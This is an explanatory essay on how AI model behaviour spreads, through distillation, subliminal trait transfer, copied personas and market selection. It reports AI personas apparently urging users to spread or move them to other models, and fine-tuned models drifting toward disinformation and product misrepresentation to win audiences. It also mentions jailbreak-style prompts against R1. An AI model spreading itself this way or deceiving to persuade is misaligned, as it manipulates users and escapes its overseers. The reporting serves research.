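A student model can score well on the main test and still lose other qualities of its teacher. The position paper *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) collects earlier findings that students differ from their teachers in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, how they handle unusual inputs, which requests they refuse and how varied their answers are. Some losses are worse in much smaller students, where compression removes the ability to tell hazards apart faster than the teacher's answers can restore it, according to *Reliability-Safety Trade-off in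 AI Distillation* (2026).

A student can also pick up behaviour that was never in the teacher's weights. DeepSeek pairs R1 with a separate risk-control system that screens its answers. On prompts designed to get around its safeguards, R1 alone gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. Screening cut this to 4.3%, mostly by refusing to answer. Downloading R1's weights copies only the unscreened model, which is the replicator in Hull's terms. A student trained on answers from the screened service instead learns from the interactor, the model and screening combined, and picks up its refusals unless the developer filters them out.

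### Models with two parents

One of the small models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, has the same 28 layers and internal dimensions as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), which used the model to detect AI-written text, describes its pretraining data as essentially Qwen's, with about 800,000 curated reasoning examples from DeepSeek added at the end. Its vocabulary and most of its general knowledge therefore come from Alibaba, while its tendency to reason at length comes from DeepSeek, so which model counts as the parent depends on the trait.

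By design, a family tree built from weights places this model under Qwen and shows no connection to R1. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), which compares seven ways of verifying lineage, labels a model as a descendant only if it inherited weights, so it puts distilled students in the same "unrelated" category as models trained independently. A count of R1's descendants by weights would leave out all six models that DeepSeek officially distilled from R1 and everything people have since made from them.

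Finding the second parent requires evidence from behaviour. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by their responses to 250 inputs. This works even if the models share no weights, but like other similarity measures, it doesn't show which model descends from which. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) found that similar output did not reliably identify a student model's teacher. The teacher's grammatical patterns persisted in the student's writing and identified the teacher more often than chance, though with many errors.

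Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, got much better results by adding an earlier version of the student. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

score = average log-probability under the student − average log-probability under the earlier version

where both averages are per token of the candidate's answers. Suppose the student's average is −0.6 for teacher A's answers and −0.9 for teacher B's. A looks like the better match. But if the earlier version already had −0.6 for A and −1.4 for B, then training improved the fit to B by 0.5 and the fit to A by nothing, so B is the likelier teacher.

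The researchers tested this on 19 students they had distilled themselves, and the score identified the right teacher out of four candidates every time. Without the earlier version, the student's log-probabilities never identified two of the three teachers. When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, the best match was DeepSeek-R1. This is weaker evidence than the controlled tests, because the method assumes a single teacher, and R1 could score well if QwQ's real teacher had also helped to train R1.

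### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some traits pass on even when the training text has no visible connection with them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment as follows:

- They instructed a teacher to love cats and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
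- They discarded every output that contained anything except numbers in the right format.
- They fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, starting from the same base model as the teacher and leaving out the instruction about cats.
- They asked the student for its favourite animal, and it often answered "cat".

The size of the effect depends on how researchers train the student. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained a student on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. The student named the cat 87% of the time when they trained only a very small adapter, but 3% of the time when they trained all of its weights.

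The effect can occur with full fine-tuning as well as with adapters. Nief and colleagues had wrongly concluded that it was an artefact of adapters, because it vanished with full fine-tuning and with adapters that were too small or too large. Adapters of different sizes need different learning rates, and when Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest adapters transferred the preference best. Full fine-tuning also worked, but it needed far more distinct examples than a small adapter. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also achieved transfer with full fine-tuning in a small model.

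Nief and colleagues had better evidence for their claim that the effect is fragile. They trained one student to prefer wolves using a prompt that introduced it as ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same introduction, but in 13.0% when given none, not much above the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tests a student under one set of instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

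Cloud and colleagues attributed the effect to the shared starting model. If teacher and student begin with the same weights, changes that make the student write the teacher's numbers also tend to move it towards the teacher's other behaviour. In a model with different weights, learning to write the same numbers should lead to changes unrelated to that behaviour.

Most later results support this. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports six attempts to pass on a preference for an animal between the OLMo and Qwen families, covering both directions. Four students chose the animal less often than before, and none gained more than 1.3 percentage points. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar pattern for skills. A teacher that could count letters with 97.6% accuracy wrote answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base model improved on its original 26.6%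 but remained far below the teacher. A student from a different base model scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control.

Tang and colleagues found that students can pick up a teacher's preference without sharing its starting model, but the effect is much weaker. They compared students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. With the same starting model, 97% of their Pythia students showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 35.3 points among those that did. With different starting weights and a different order of training data, 19% showed a stronger preference than any control, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

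In their on-policy experiments, however, where the teacher supplied probabilities, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This was partly because the student had access to the teacher's probabilities for animal names. Transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed those names from the calculation, so this signal was less hidden than the one in the numbers.

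The copies are also imperfect. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop a preference similar to the teacher's but not the same. This raises m in the growth formula for the exact trait, although a broader trait such as "likes large cats" might still pass on.

These results suggest that hidden traits pass mostly within one developer's lineage. A company that trains a new assistant on an old one's answers, using the same base model, may pass on quirks that nobody chose and that no filter would catch. A rival that trains a different base model on those answers mainly picks up what is visible in the text. In the cat experiments, the teacher model was instructed to love cats, and the student model acquired that preference in its weights, so a temporary instruction can become a lasting trait of the next model.

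### The dispute over American models

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also consider DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it excludes the cost of the extracted data.

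The agencies' account of DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. It says DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025 on the outputs of models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The list of models may apply to later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 can't have contributed to the original R1.

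The evidence for the general practice is firmer, because Chinese researchers have published accounts of it. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). In one 2024 case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University took about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These cases are far smaller than the campaigns the agencies allege.

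US officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official said the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

The same official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The R1 results suggest that both distillation and a developer's own training can produce large gains. Measuring how much each contributed would require training the same model with and without data from American models, and no such comparison is public.

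A developer can't easily stop others from copying its model's behaviour, because it makes money by selling the model's answers. Somebody who sends 10,000 mathematics questions may run a tutoring company or a rival laboratory, and the answers are equally useful to both. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the answer to one expensive query. At a hypothetical five cents an answer, a set of 800,000 examples would cost $40,000.

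When a rival distils a model, it trains a student that copies the model's behaviour but not its weights. If the student is cheaper, customers may leave the teacher, making it less likely to stay in use and reducing the revenue for its successors. The behaviour can therefore spread while the lineage it came from shrinks. Distillation can also hold back the student's lineage. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying heavily on it could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

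The US agencies advise companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Honest customers who came under suspicion would then pay for worse service. Developers might also change the teacher model. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports adjusting teachers so that students learned more from them, or so that the teachers became "undistillable". Resistance to copying would lower a model's b among rivals and might raise its s, if customers then had fewer substitutes.

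American companies also borrow from Chinese ones, mostly by using their open weights. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers have built products on Chinese models. If a Chinese company trained one of those models on Claude's answers, some of Claude's behaviour has returned to the United States in that model's weights.

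### Model-written text in later training data

Behaviour can also spread without anyone choosing a teacher model. People post chatbot answers online, and developers later collect those pages as training data. Some models have wrongly introduced themselves as ChatGPT, probably because their training data contained so many of its answers. A model that stays in wide use contributes more of this text, so it can influence later models even if nobody makes a derivative of it.

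As Feng and colleagues point out, models now also filter training text, label which answers are better and judge other models' outputs. Filtering alone can pass on a trait. In logit-linear selection, researchers take existing pairs of preferred and rejected answers, instruct a model to favour something, and measure how much the instruction widens the gap in log-probability between the two answers. If the gap is 1.0 without the instruction and 1.6 with it, the pair scores 0.6. Feng and colleagues trained student models on the highest-scoring pairs and found that many acquired the preference, even though the instructed model had written none of the text.

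Nobody can trace most of these influences to a particular parent model. A web page may mix human writing with the output of several models, and a later model may train on billions of such pages. Counting a model's descendants is therefore almost impossible, but researchers could still track how common a trait becomes from one generation of models to the next.

### Personas that users pass on

Users can move behaviour between models by copying a prompt. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) draws on a review of hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts, many of whose owners said they had "awakened" a character in ChatGPT. The characters were strikingly alike and shared a preoccupation with spirals, recursion and AI consciousness. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. The vast majority of cases began with GPT-4o.

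The users posted "seeds", prompts that replicate a character by bringing out a similar one in another person's chat, and "spores", records that help a particular character persist by letting someone restore it. Users also moved characters to other companies' models, often after the chatbot had suggested it. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and they worked about half the time. At that rate, if each character lasted only one period, the number of characters would grow only if each one led to more than two seeding attempts on average.

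Lopez thinks of the persona as an agent that uses the model as its substrate, and considers most of these personas parasitic, mainly because they reinforce users' false beliefs. But Lopez also notes that parasites in nature usually don't intend anything. Douglas argues in *Persona Parasitology* that the underlying pattern of information replicates, and that the persona is more like a symptom. If so, a persona could express entirely sincere goodwill while the pattern behind it spread in a way that harms users.

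Selection can make personas look purposeful even if none of them pursues anything. Suppose 1,000 people have long chats with unusual characters, and 20 of the characters suggest posting about them online. If half of those 20 users post, and 1% of the other 980 do, about half of the characters that appear online will have encouraged it, compared with 2% of all the characters. Anyone who studies personas through Reddit posts, as Lopez did, will therefore see the ones that promote their own spread far more often than they occur in chats.

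Lopez describes seeds that users and chatbots deliberately designed and tested, so chance variation is not the whole explanation. But deliberate design doesn't establish that the persona has a lasting goal. A model can write about wanting to spread as part of a role that its user has encouraged, and many users may believe they are helping a conscious being. Stronger evidence of a lasting goal would be a persona that kept trying to spread in separate chats without encouragement, and changed its methods when one stopped working. Until someone finds such evidence, it is more reasonable to regard these personas as the ones that happened to spread, with a good deal of human help.

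Douglas proposes a way to test the evolutionary account. Personas that depend on a long private relationship should become relatively harmless, since they need the user to keep coming back. Those that spread through training data could be much more harmful, because the user only has to upload the text once. Douglas expected distinct strains by late 2026, and wrote that it would be evidence against strong selection if the personas still looked alike by then. The available models also change quickly. Since OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, users who want to keep a GPT-4o persona there have had to recreate it on a newer model, which may not reproduce it faithfully.

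## How developers and buyers choose models

Most fine-tunes, downloads and paid requests begin with someone choosing one model over others, though some behaviour spreads without any such choice, as when users paste a prompt that recreates a persona. Whether these choices favour particular behaviour depends on how people make them. Researchers in cultural evolution have long asked the same question about tools, first names and beliefs.

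### How people decide what to copy

In *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson describe several ways people choose what to copy. The simplest is to judge the alternatives by their results. A company does this when it runs three models on 200 of its own support tickets and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes. The chosen model spreads because of what it does, so this way of choosing comes closest to selecting for behaviour.

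People can also go by popularity. Imagine that 60% of developers use model A and the rest use model B, which is equally good. A newcomer who copies one developer at random picks A with probability 0.6. A newcomer who asks three developers and follows the majority picks A with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If everyone chooses again by this rule, A's share passes 97% after five rounds, although its only advantage was an early lead. Boyd and Richerson use "conformity" only for cases like this, where the majority gains more than its proportional share of imitators.

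Choosing by prestige means copying successful or admired people, often including habits that had nothing to do with their success. A start-up might build on the model a famous laboratory uses, and adopt the laboratory's prompts and settings too, without testing whether any of them help.

Boyd and Richerson treat directed variation, which they call "guided variation", separately because it changes what people pass on rather than which version they copy. For example, a developer might train a model to answer in shorter sentences and then publish it.

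In *Explaining Culture* (1996), the French anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people seldom copy ideas faithfully. He argues that they rebuild an idea from partial evidence and tend to end up near certain easily reached forms, which he calls attractors. If a careless storyteller has the hunter rescue only the grandmother from the wolf's belly, listeners who retell the story will probably have him rescue Little Red Riding Hood too. Computers copy weights exactly, so attraction has little to do with copying them, but it may matter for anything developers have to rebuild. Teams at several companies could each write their own examples of a good assistant's answers and arrive at much the same courteous manner without copying one another.

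Laufer and colleagues found that on Hugging Face, the descriptions of fine-tunes of the same parent resemble each other more than they resemble the parent's, and that licences drift towards permissive ones. Directed variation is the most natural explanation. Popularity or prestige might explain why so many developers started from the same parent, but not why they made similar changes. Attraction might also explain the similar changes, if developers filling in the same form settle on the same familiar answers.

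### Neutral copying as a null model

A model can also become popular by luck. In *Random Drift and Culture Change* (2004), Alexander Bentley, Matthew Hahn and Stephen Shennan showed that a process with no preferences could reproduce the popularity of first names, technology patents and styles of prehistoric pottery. *Turnover Rate of Popularity Charts in Neutral Models* (Evans and Giometto, 2011) describes this process in a population of N individuals who each have one item. At every step, they all choose again. Each individual picks something entirely new with probability μ, and otherwise copies the previous choice of a random member of the population.

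Under neutral copying, no item is better than any other, but an item that gains followers by chance is then more likely to be copied, so chance differences accumulate. This therefore predicts that a few items will be very popular and most will be rare. It also predicts that the list of the most popular items will keep changing at a steady rate.

Downloads are unevenly distributed, as neutral copying predicts. In Friedman's snapshot of the 3,000 most-downloaded models, the top 500 had 79.1% of the downloads. This is weak evidence for neutral copying, since large differences in quality, or tutorials that all load the same model, could produce an equally uneven distribution.

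The second prediction is more specific. Bentley and other colleagues later proposed that the number of new entries in a list of the top y items is, per step,

y√μ

If one choice in a hundred goes to something new, a top 25 should gain 25 × √0.01 = 2.5 entries per step. Evans and Giometto checked this with simulations and found it only approximately right. They count departures from the list as well as arrivals, so their turnover, z, is about twice as large. For big populations their best fit was

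z = 1.79 × μ^0.558 × y^0.879 × N^0.091

With 10,000 individuals and the same μ, this gives 5.4 changes, or about 2.7 new entries. The simpler formula is close enough for most purposes, although it leaves out a weak effect of population size.

Hugging Face's most-downloaded models seem to change much more slowly, since none of the top 25 between January and August 2026 came out that year. But the predicted turnover depends heavily on what counts as a choice. The site gained about 530,000 models in those seven months, or some 76,000 a month. If each of its 13 million users makes one choice a month and each new model is one novel choice, then μ, the share of choices that are novel, is about 0.006, and the top 25 should gain 1.9 models a month, or 13 in seven months. If every download is a choice instead, Friedman's figures imply about 2.8 billion choices, apparently for one month. That gives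 a μ of 0.000027 and about 0.9 new entries in seven months, which would make the observed stability unremarkable.

The comparison has other problems. The formula counts an old model that climbs from 26th place as an entry, so a list without 2026 models may still have changed. The ranking also adds up seven months of downloads instead of comparing successive monthly lists. Evans and Giometto found that the simple formula fails in the Moran model, where individuals choose again one at a time. The Moran model describes software better, because developers don't all switch AI models at once. Slow turnover in downloads is therefore poor evidence either for or against neutral copying.

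The speed at which new models rise in the paid market is much better evidence against neutral copying. Under neutral copying, an item's expected share never grows. Among 10,000 individuals, a new item that starts with one follower has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000 followers, and would typically need hundreds of steps to get there. Yet *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ten leading models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had around 60% of usage, and that none of them had existed in February. People clearly preferred something about these models or heard much more about them. The reasons could include ability, price, brand and publicity.

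### Songs that won because they were winning

The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts measured the effect of popularity in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 people visited a website where they could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest entered one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song.

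Seeing the download counts widened the gap between popular and unpopular songs and made the winners harder to predict. One song, "Lockdown" by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger when the website sorted the songs by downloads. Quality still mattered somewhat, as the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

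In a follow-up, Salganik and Watts showed some visitors a false ranking that put the least popular songs on top. Many songs kept the popularity the researchers had invented for them, though the best ones eventually recovered.

Hugging Face displays download counts and likes, and OpenRouter publishes a ranking that Demirer and colleagues call influential, so the same process could operate among models. It is probably weaker there because a developer can test whether a model's code runs, while a listener has only personal taste to go on. But few developers can test hundreds of models, and popularity may decide which three or four they try.

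The experiment also shows why a single history is hard to interpret. Salganik and colleagues could compare eight worlds, but there is only one market for AI models, and nobody can rerun 2024 to see whether Qwen would overtake Llama again. A hosting site could get part of the answer by hiding download counts from a random group of users and comparing what they download with what other users download.

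### Likes and downloads

Hugging Face users can like models as well as download them. Only one model was among both the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded in 2026, according to theCUBE Research. Likes go mainly to prominent launches. 凤凰网 reports that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, received more than 13,000 likes in its first month, a record for the site, and nearly 19,000 within three months. The most downloaded models are mostly small and several years old. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose very large Kimi models attract a lot of attention, had about 1/55 as many downloads as Qwen.

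The market appears to favour large new models if success is measured by likes, but small old ones if it is measured by downloads. theCUBE Research treats likes as a sign of attention and downloads as a sign of adoption, which is broadly right. People can like a model without running it, and many who like a model with a trillion weights have no machine that could hold it.

The two lists differ partly because a person can like a model only once but can download it any number of times. Likes could still predict downloads fairly well across the whole site, even though the lists share only one model, because two lists of 25 drawn at random from almost three million models would almost never share any. A more informative test would compare likes with the number of separate users, for models of similar size and age.

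### What economists have measured

Paid requests are a better record of use than likes or downloads because each one costs the customer money. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) collected daily usage data for 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined what happened when three new models appeared. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues extended the analysis to December 2025 and added records of individual companies' usage on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, from July 2023 to June 2025.

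When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose. Demand for GPT-4o and DeepSeek's models did not obviously change. Claude 4 Sonnet later displaced 3.7 in the same way, although many customers stayed with 3.7. Usage of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, grew quickly without a visible fall in usage of rival models.

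So a new Claude version mostly competed with its predecessor, and the lineage kept its customers. However, these before-and-after comparisons have no control group, and OpenRouter's daily traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens to over 250 billion during Fradkin's study. A rival could therefore have lost customers to a new model while its total usage held steady or rose.

Fradkin was puzzled that customers stayed with Claude. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark, while Gemini cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, that customers may have trusted the brand, or that coding tools may have worked better with it. Only the first explanation would mean that customers preferred the model's behaviour.

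Fradkin's paper left open how price affects use. Demirer and colleagues estimated this from open-weight models, which several hosting companies often sell at different prices. They compared hosts offering the same model on the same day, controlling for speed and for lasting differences between hosts. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.1% more tokens used. The estimate was half as large when they compared all models together, because better models tend to cost more and attract more use.

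Some of this response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can pick the host for a customer and takes price into account. A larger limitation is that all the hosts run the same weights, so customers who switch between them are choosing a supplier and can't favour one model's traits over another's.

Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10% lower had only 0.5–0.7% more usage. That figure probably understates the effect of price, again because better models cost more. Neither estimate measures how many customers would switch models after a price cut. Price changes to closed models could provide a test, but they occurred in only 1.8% of weekly observations, compared with 5.5% for open models.

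On Azure, the share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Most of those companies still relied on one model for over 90% of their usage, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that they were mainly experimenting with the others. At the time, Azure offered few widely used models other than OpenAI's, so companies with a broader choice might divide their usage more.

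Fradkin found a much more even mix of models inside popular applications. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied on several models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. An application pools the requests of many people, each of whom may use only one model, so this finding is consistent with the Azure result. It does mean that a model's success can look different when measured by customers rather than tokens. For example, a company that tries five models in a month and settles on one counts as a customer of all five.

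### The evidence for each reason

The best-supported reason for choosing a model is capability. Demirer and colleagues scored models with an index that combines eight benchmarks. The median score, weighted by the tokens each model processed, rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025, while the average price customers paid stayed roughly constant. As capable models became cheaper, customers moved to better ones instead of just spending less. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) found that developers stay at the frontier of quality and price for only a few months, and that the number who have reached it rose from two to eight in three years.

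Many customers choose models that are less capable than the best available. In December 2025, 90% of tokens went through models that scored about 0.6 or less, when the best available scored over 0.7. The average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Selection for capability therefore depends on the task, and beyond some level many customers stop paying for more.

Size is the next factor, at least for models that people run themselves. Among the language models that Lambert and Brand track, those with fewer than ten billion weights account for about 75% of downloads. Automated downloads inflate this share, but memory does limit which models people can run. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion weights needs 16 gigabytes of memory and one with 70 billion needs 140, far more than most laptops have. When a small model spreads because of its size, its manner spreads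 too, even if nobody chose the model for that.

The evidence on price is mixed, but a low price is clearly not enough to win usage. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same index score, yet their share of OpenRouter tokens rose from 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and was back at 25% by December. In Aubakirova and colleagues' data, Gemini 2.0 Flash cost nearly three times as much per token as Qwen 2 7B Instruct but had almost 6,000 times the usage. Price seems to matter most once several models are good enough for a task. Customers paid an average of $0.17 per million input tokens for translation and $1.40 for search-engine optimisation.

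Hardware fit overlaps with size as a reason for choosing a model, and there is less direct evidence for it. Lambert and Brand attribute the lasting popularity of models with 32 and 70 billion weights to common hardware configurations. theCUBE Research reports that repositories supporting GGUF, the format for personal computers, grew by 464%, compared with about 16% for those associated with two standard programming libraries. The GGUF figure reflects how many conversions people upload, and one person with a script can upload hundreds.

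Developers may pick the default model because others do, as in the music experiment, but this effect is hard to separate from quality. Mistral, Llama and Qwen were each in turn the usual starting point for fine-tuning, and Hugging Face describes Qwen as part of developers' "default workflow", in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. However, each change of default followed the release of strong new models, so being the default did not protect Mistral or Llama for long. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model tend to take the best one. If so, the size of Qwen's lead in adoption is a poor measure of how much better it is.

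Where a developer places a model can also change who uses it. Until late November 2025, programming often made up more than 80% of the usage of xAI's models on OpenRouter. Usage then suddenly broadened to include more roleplay and academic work, at about the time xAI made a model free in some consumer applications. Because the model was both free and prominently placed, the effects of placement and price can't be separated.

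Evidence is weakest for the effect of licences on model choice. Over 60% of the licences that developers declare on Hugging Face are permissive, but this share doesn't show how many people chose those models. Researchers also disagree about which licences are permissive. Lambert and Brand credit Llama 3's success partly to its "permissive license", while Laufer and colleagues place Llama's licences among the restrictive ones that developers tend to abandon. The effect of a licence would be much easier to isolate if a developer relicensed an existing model without changing its weights or price.

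## Whether selection acts on model behaviour

A trait can spread without anyone choosing it. When people pick a model because it is small, for example, its manner spreads too. The philosopher Elliott Sober explained this kind of effect in *The Nature of Selection* (1984) with a child's toy, a closed tube containing balls of several sizes. Each size has its own colour, and the smallest balls are green. Shelves divide the tube into levels, and the holes in each shelf are smaller than those in the shelf above. After a good shake, only green balls reach the bottom. Sober called this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size, because the balls got through by being small, and a large ball painted green would not reach the bottom.

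The covariance in the Price equation doesn't show whether a trait causes success or only accompanies it. Suppose 40 of 100 models flatter their users, and 30 of those 40 write good code. Of the 60 that don't flatter, 20 write good code. A company tests all of them on coding alone and keeps the 50 that pass. Flatterers now make up 60% of the models, up from 40%, although the company never considered flattery. A researcher could discover this by comparing models that code equally well, because the flatterers among them were no more likely to be kept. A more reliable test is to change only a model's manner and see whether its success changes.

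Writing good code is a capability, something a model can do. Flattery, refusing requests and admitting ignorance are dispositions, tendencies to behave one way when the model could behave another. Customers can often check code by running it, but they have more trouble telling whether praise was deserved. Evidence that customers move to more capable models therefore doesn't show that they are choosing any disposition, even if some dispositions become more common as a result.

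### Arithmetic under two payment rules

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) that market rules can change how a population of AI agents behaves even if no agent learns. Their 20 agents all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, they paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, they paid one unit for each token they wrote, and there was no fine for errors.

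When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and a new one replaced it. To make the new agent, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude write a variation of its prompt. In a condition without selection, they removed two random agents each round, and any agent could become a parent. They ran each condition ten times.

| | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founding lineages left, of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
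|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

At the start, an average agent lost about 210 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it in the fifth round. An agent broke even if it was right 80% of the time in the accuracy market, or wrote 100 tokens per answer in the token market. The agents didn't know the payment rules, got no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds. Claude didn't know the rules either when it rewrote the prompts. The two populations diverged only because different prompts survived and left copies in each market.

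Accuracy also rose without selection, though the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. It may have happened because Claude's rewrites tended to make the prompts more elaborate. The apparent size of the market effects therefore depends on the baseline. Compared with the first round, accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market and fell 27 in the token market. Compared with the condition without selection, it was 27 points higher in the accuracy market and 57 lower in the token market. The second comparison isolates selection better, but it may understate the gain because the accuracy market replaced only 0.74 agents a round, which gave rewriting less chance to improve its prompts. Pilgrim and colleagues attribute both accuracy changes and the fall in tokens to selection, but not the rise in tokens in the accuracy market.

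Accuracy collapsed in the market where only tokens cost money. Accuracy and token use are correlated traits, meaning they tend to change together because they share a cause. Claude is much more likely to get a long multiplication right if it writes out the intermediate steps, which uses more tokens. Across 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. It was nearly as strong without selection, so the markets did not create it. In Sober's terms, the token market selected for brevity, and accuracy fell as a side effect. Late prompts in that market included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the accuracy market included "Double-check your calculations".

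The agents all ran on the same weights, so they kept the capability to multiply large numbers, but they couldn't use it once they had lost the disposition to work problems out.

Comparing the surviving lineages helps to separate selection from luck. The token market and the condition without selection both replaced about two agents a round, so chance alone should have eliminated a similar number of founding lineages in each. Yet in eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened without selection. Profit helped a lineage by keeping its agents out of bankruptcy (s in the growth formula) and by making them eligible as parents (b). Pilgrim and colleagues don't report the two effects separately, but others could calculate them from the published data.

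The experiment shows that selection on one trait can change another that the market didn't price. It is much weaker evidence about what the real market favours. The agents inherited prompts, not weights, the only task was arithmetic, and they all used one model with extended thinking switched off. A model that could multiply accurately without writing out the steps might not show the same correlation. Most customers care about both cost and correctness, but the researchers didn't test a market that priced both. They argue, reasonably, that the token market resembles work where customers watch their bills but can't or don't check the answers.

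### Training models to win an audience

Developers can also apply market pressure to a model's weights by training it on whichever of its answers people prefer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and GPT-4o mini chose between them while playing a simulated audience of 20 people with different biographies. El and Zou then fine-tuned each model on the winning versions. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience members' comments.

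With the second method, the trained models beat the originals in between 50.5% and 57.5% of comparisons on new items. GPT-4o then checked the texts for several kinds of harm, with these results for the same method:

| Harm | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
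| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became both more popular and less false. The paper's abstract emphasises relative increases, which sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. For example, Qwen's 188.6% increase in disinformation was a rise from 1.7% to 4.8%.

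Falsehood seems to have caused little of the competitive success in El and Zou's experiments, although they conclude that competing successfully means sacrificing honesty. Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons after training, 5.9 points more than an even split, but only 2.6% of them misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches won, they would add just 1.3 points, since half would have won anyway. Most of the gain must have come from other changes in the writing, unless GPT-4o missed many false claims. For Qwen, the simpler training method raised misrepresentation from 0.9% to 1.4% and improved its sales by less than a tenth of a point. The training probably selected mostly for persuasive writing, and some falsehoods appeared as a side effect. Populist rhetoric, by contrast, could have won a good share of the votes, because it appeared in a quarter or more of the campaign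 statements.

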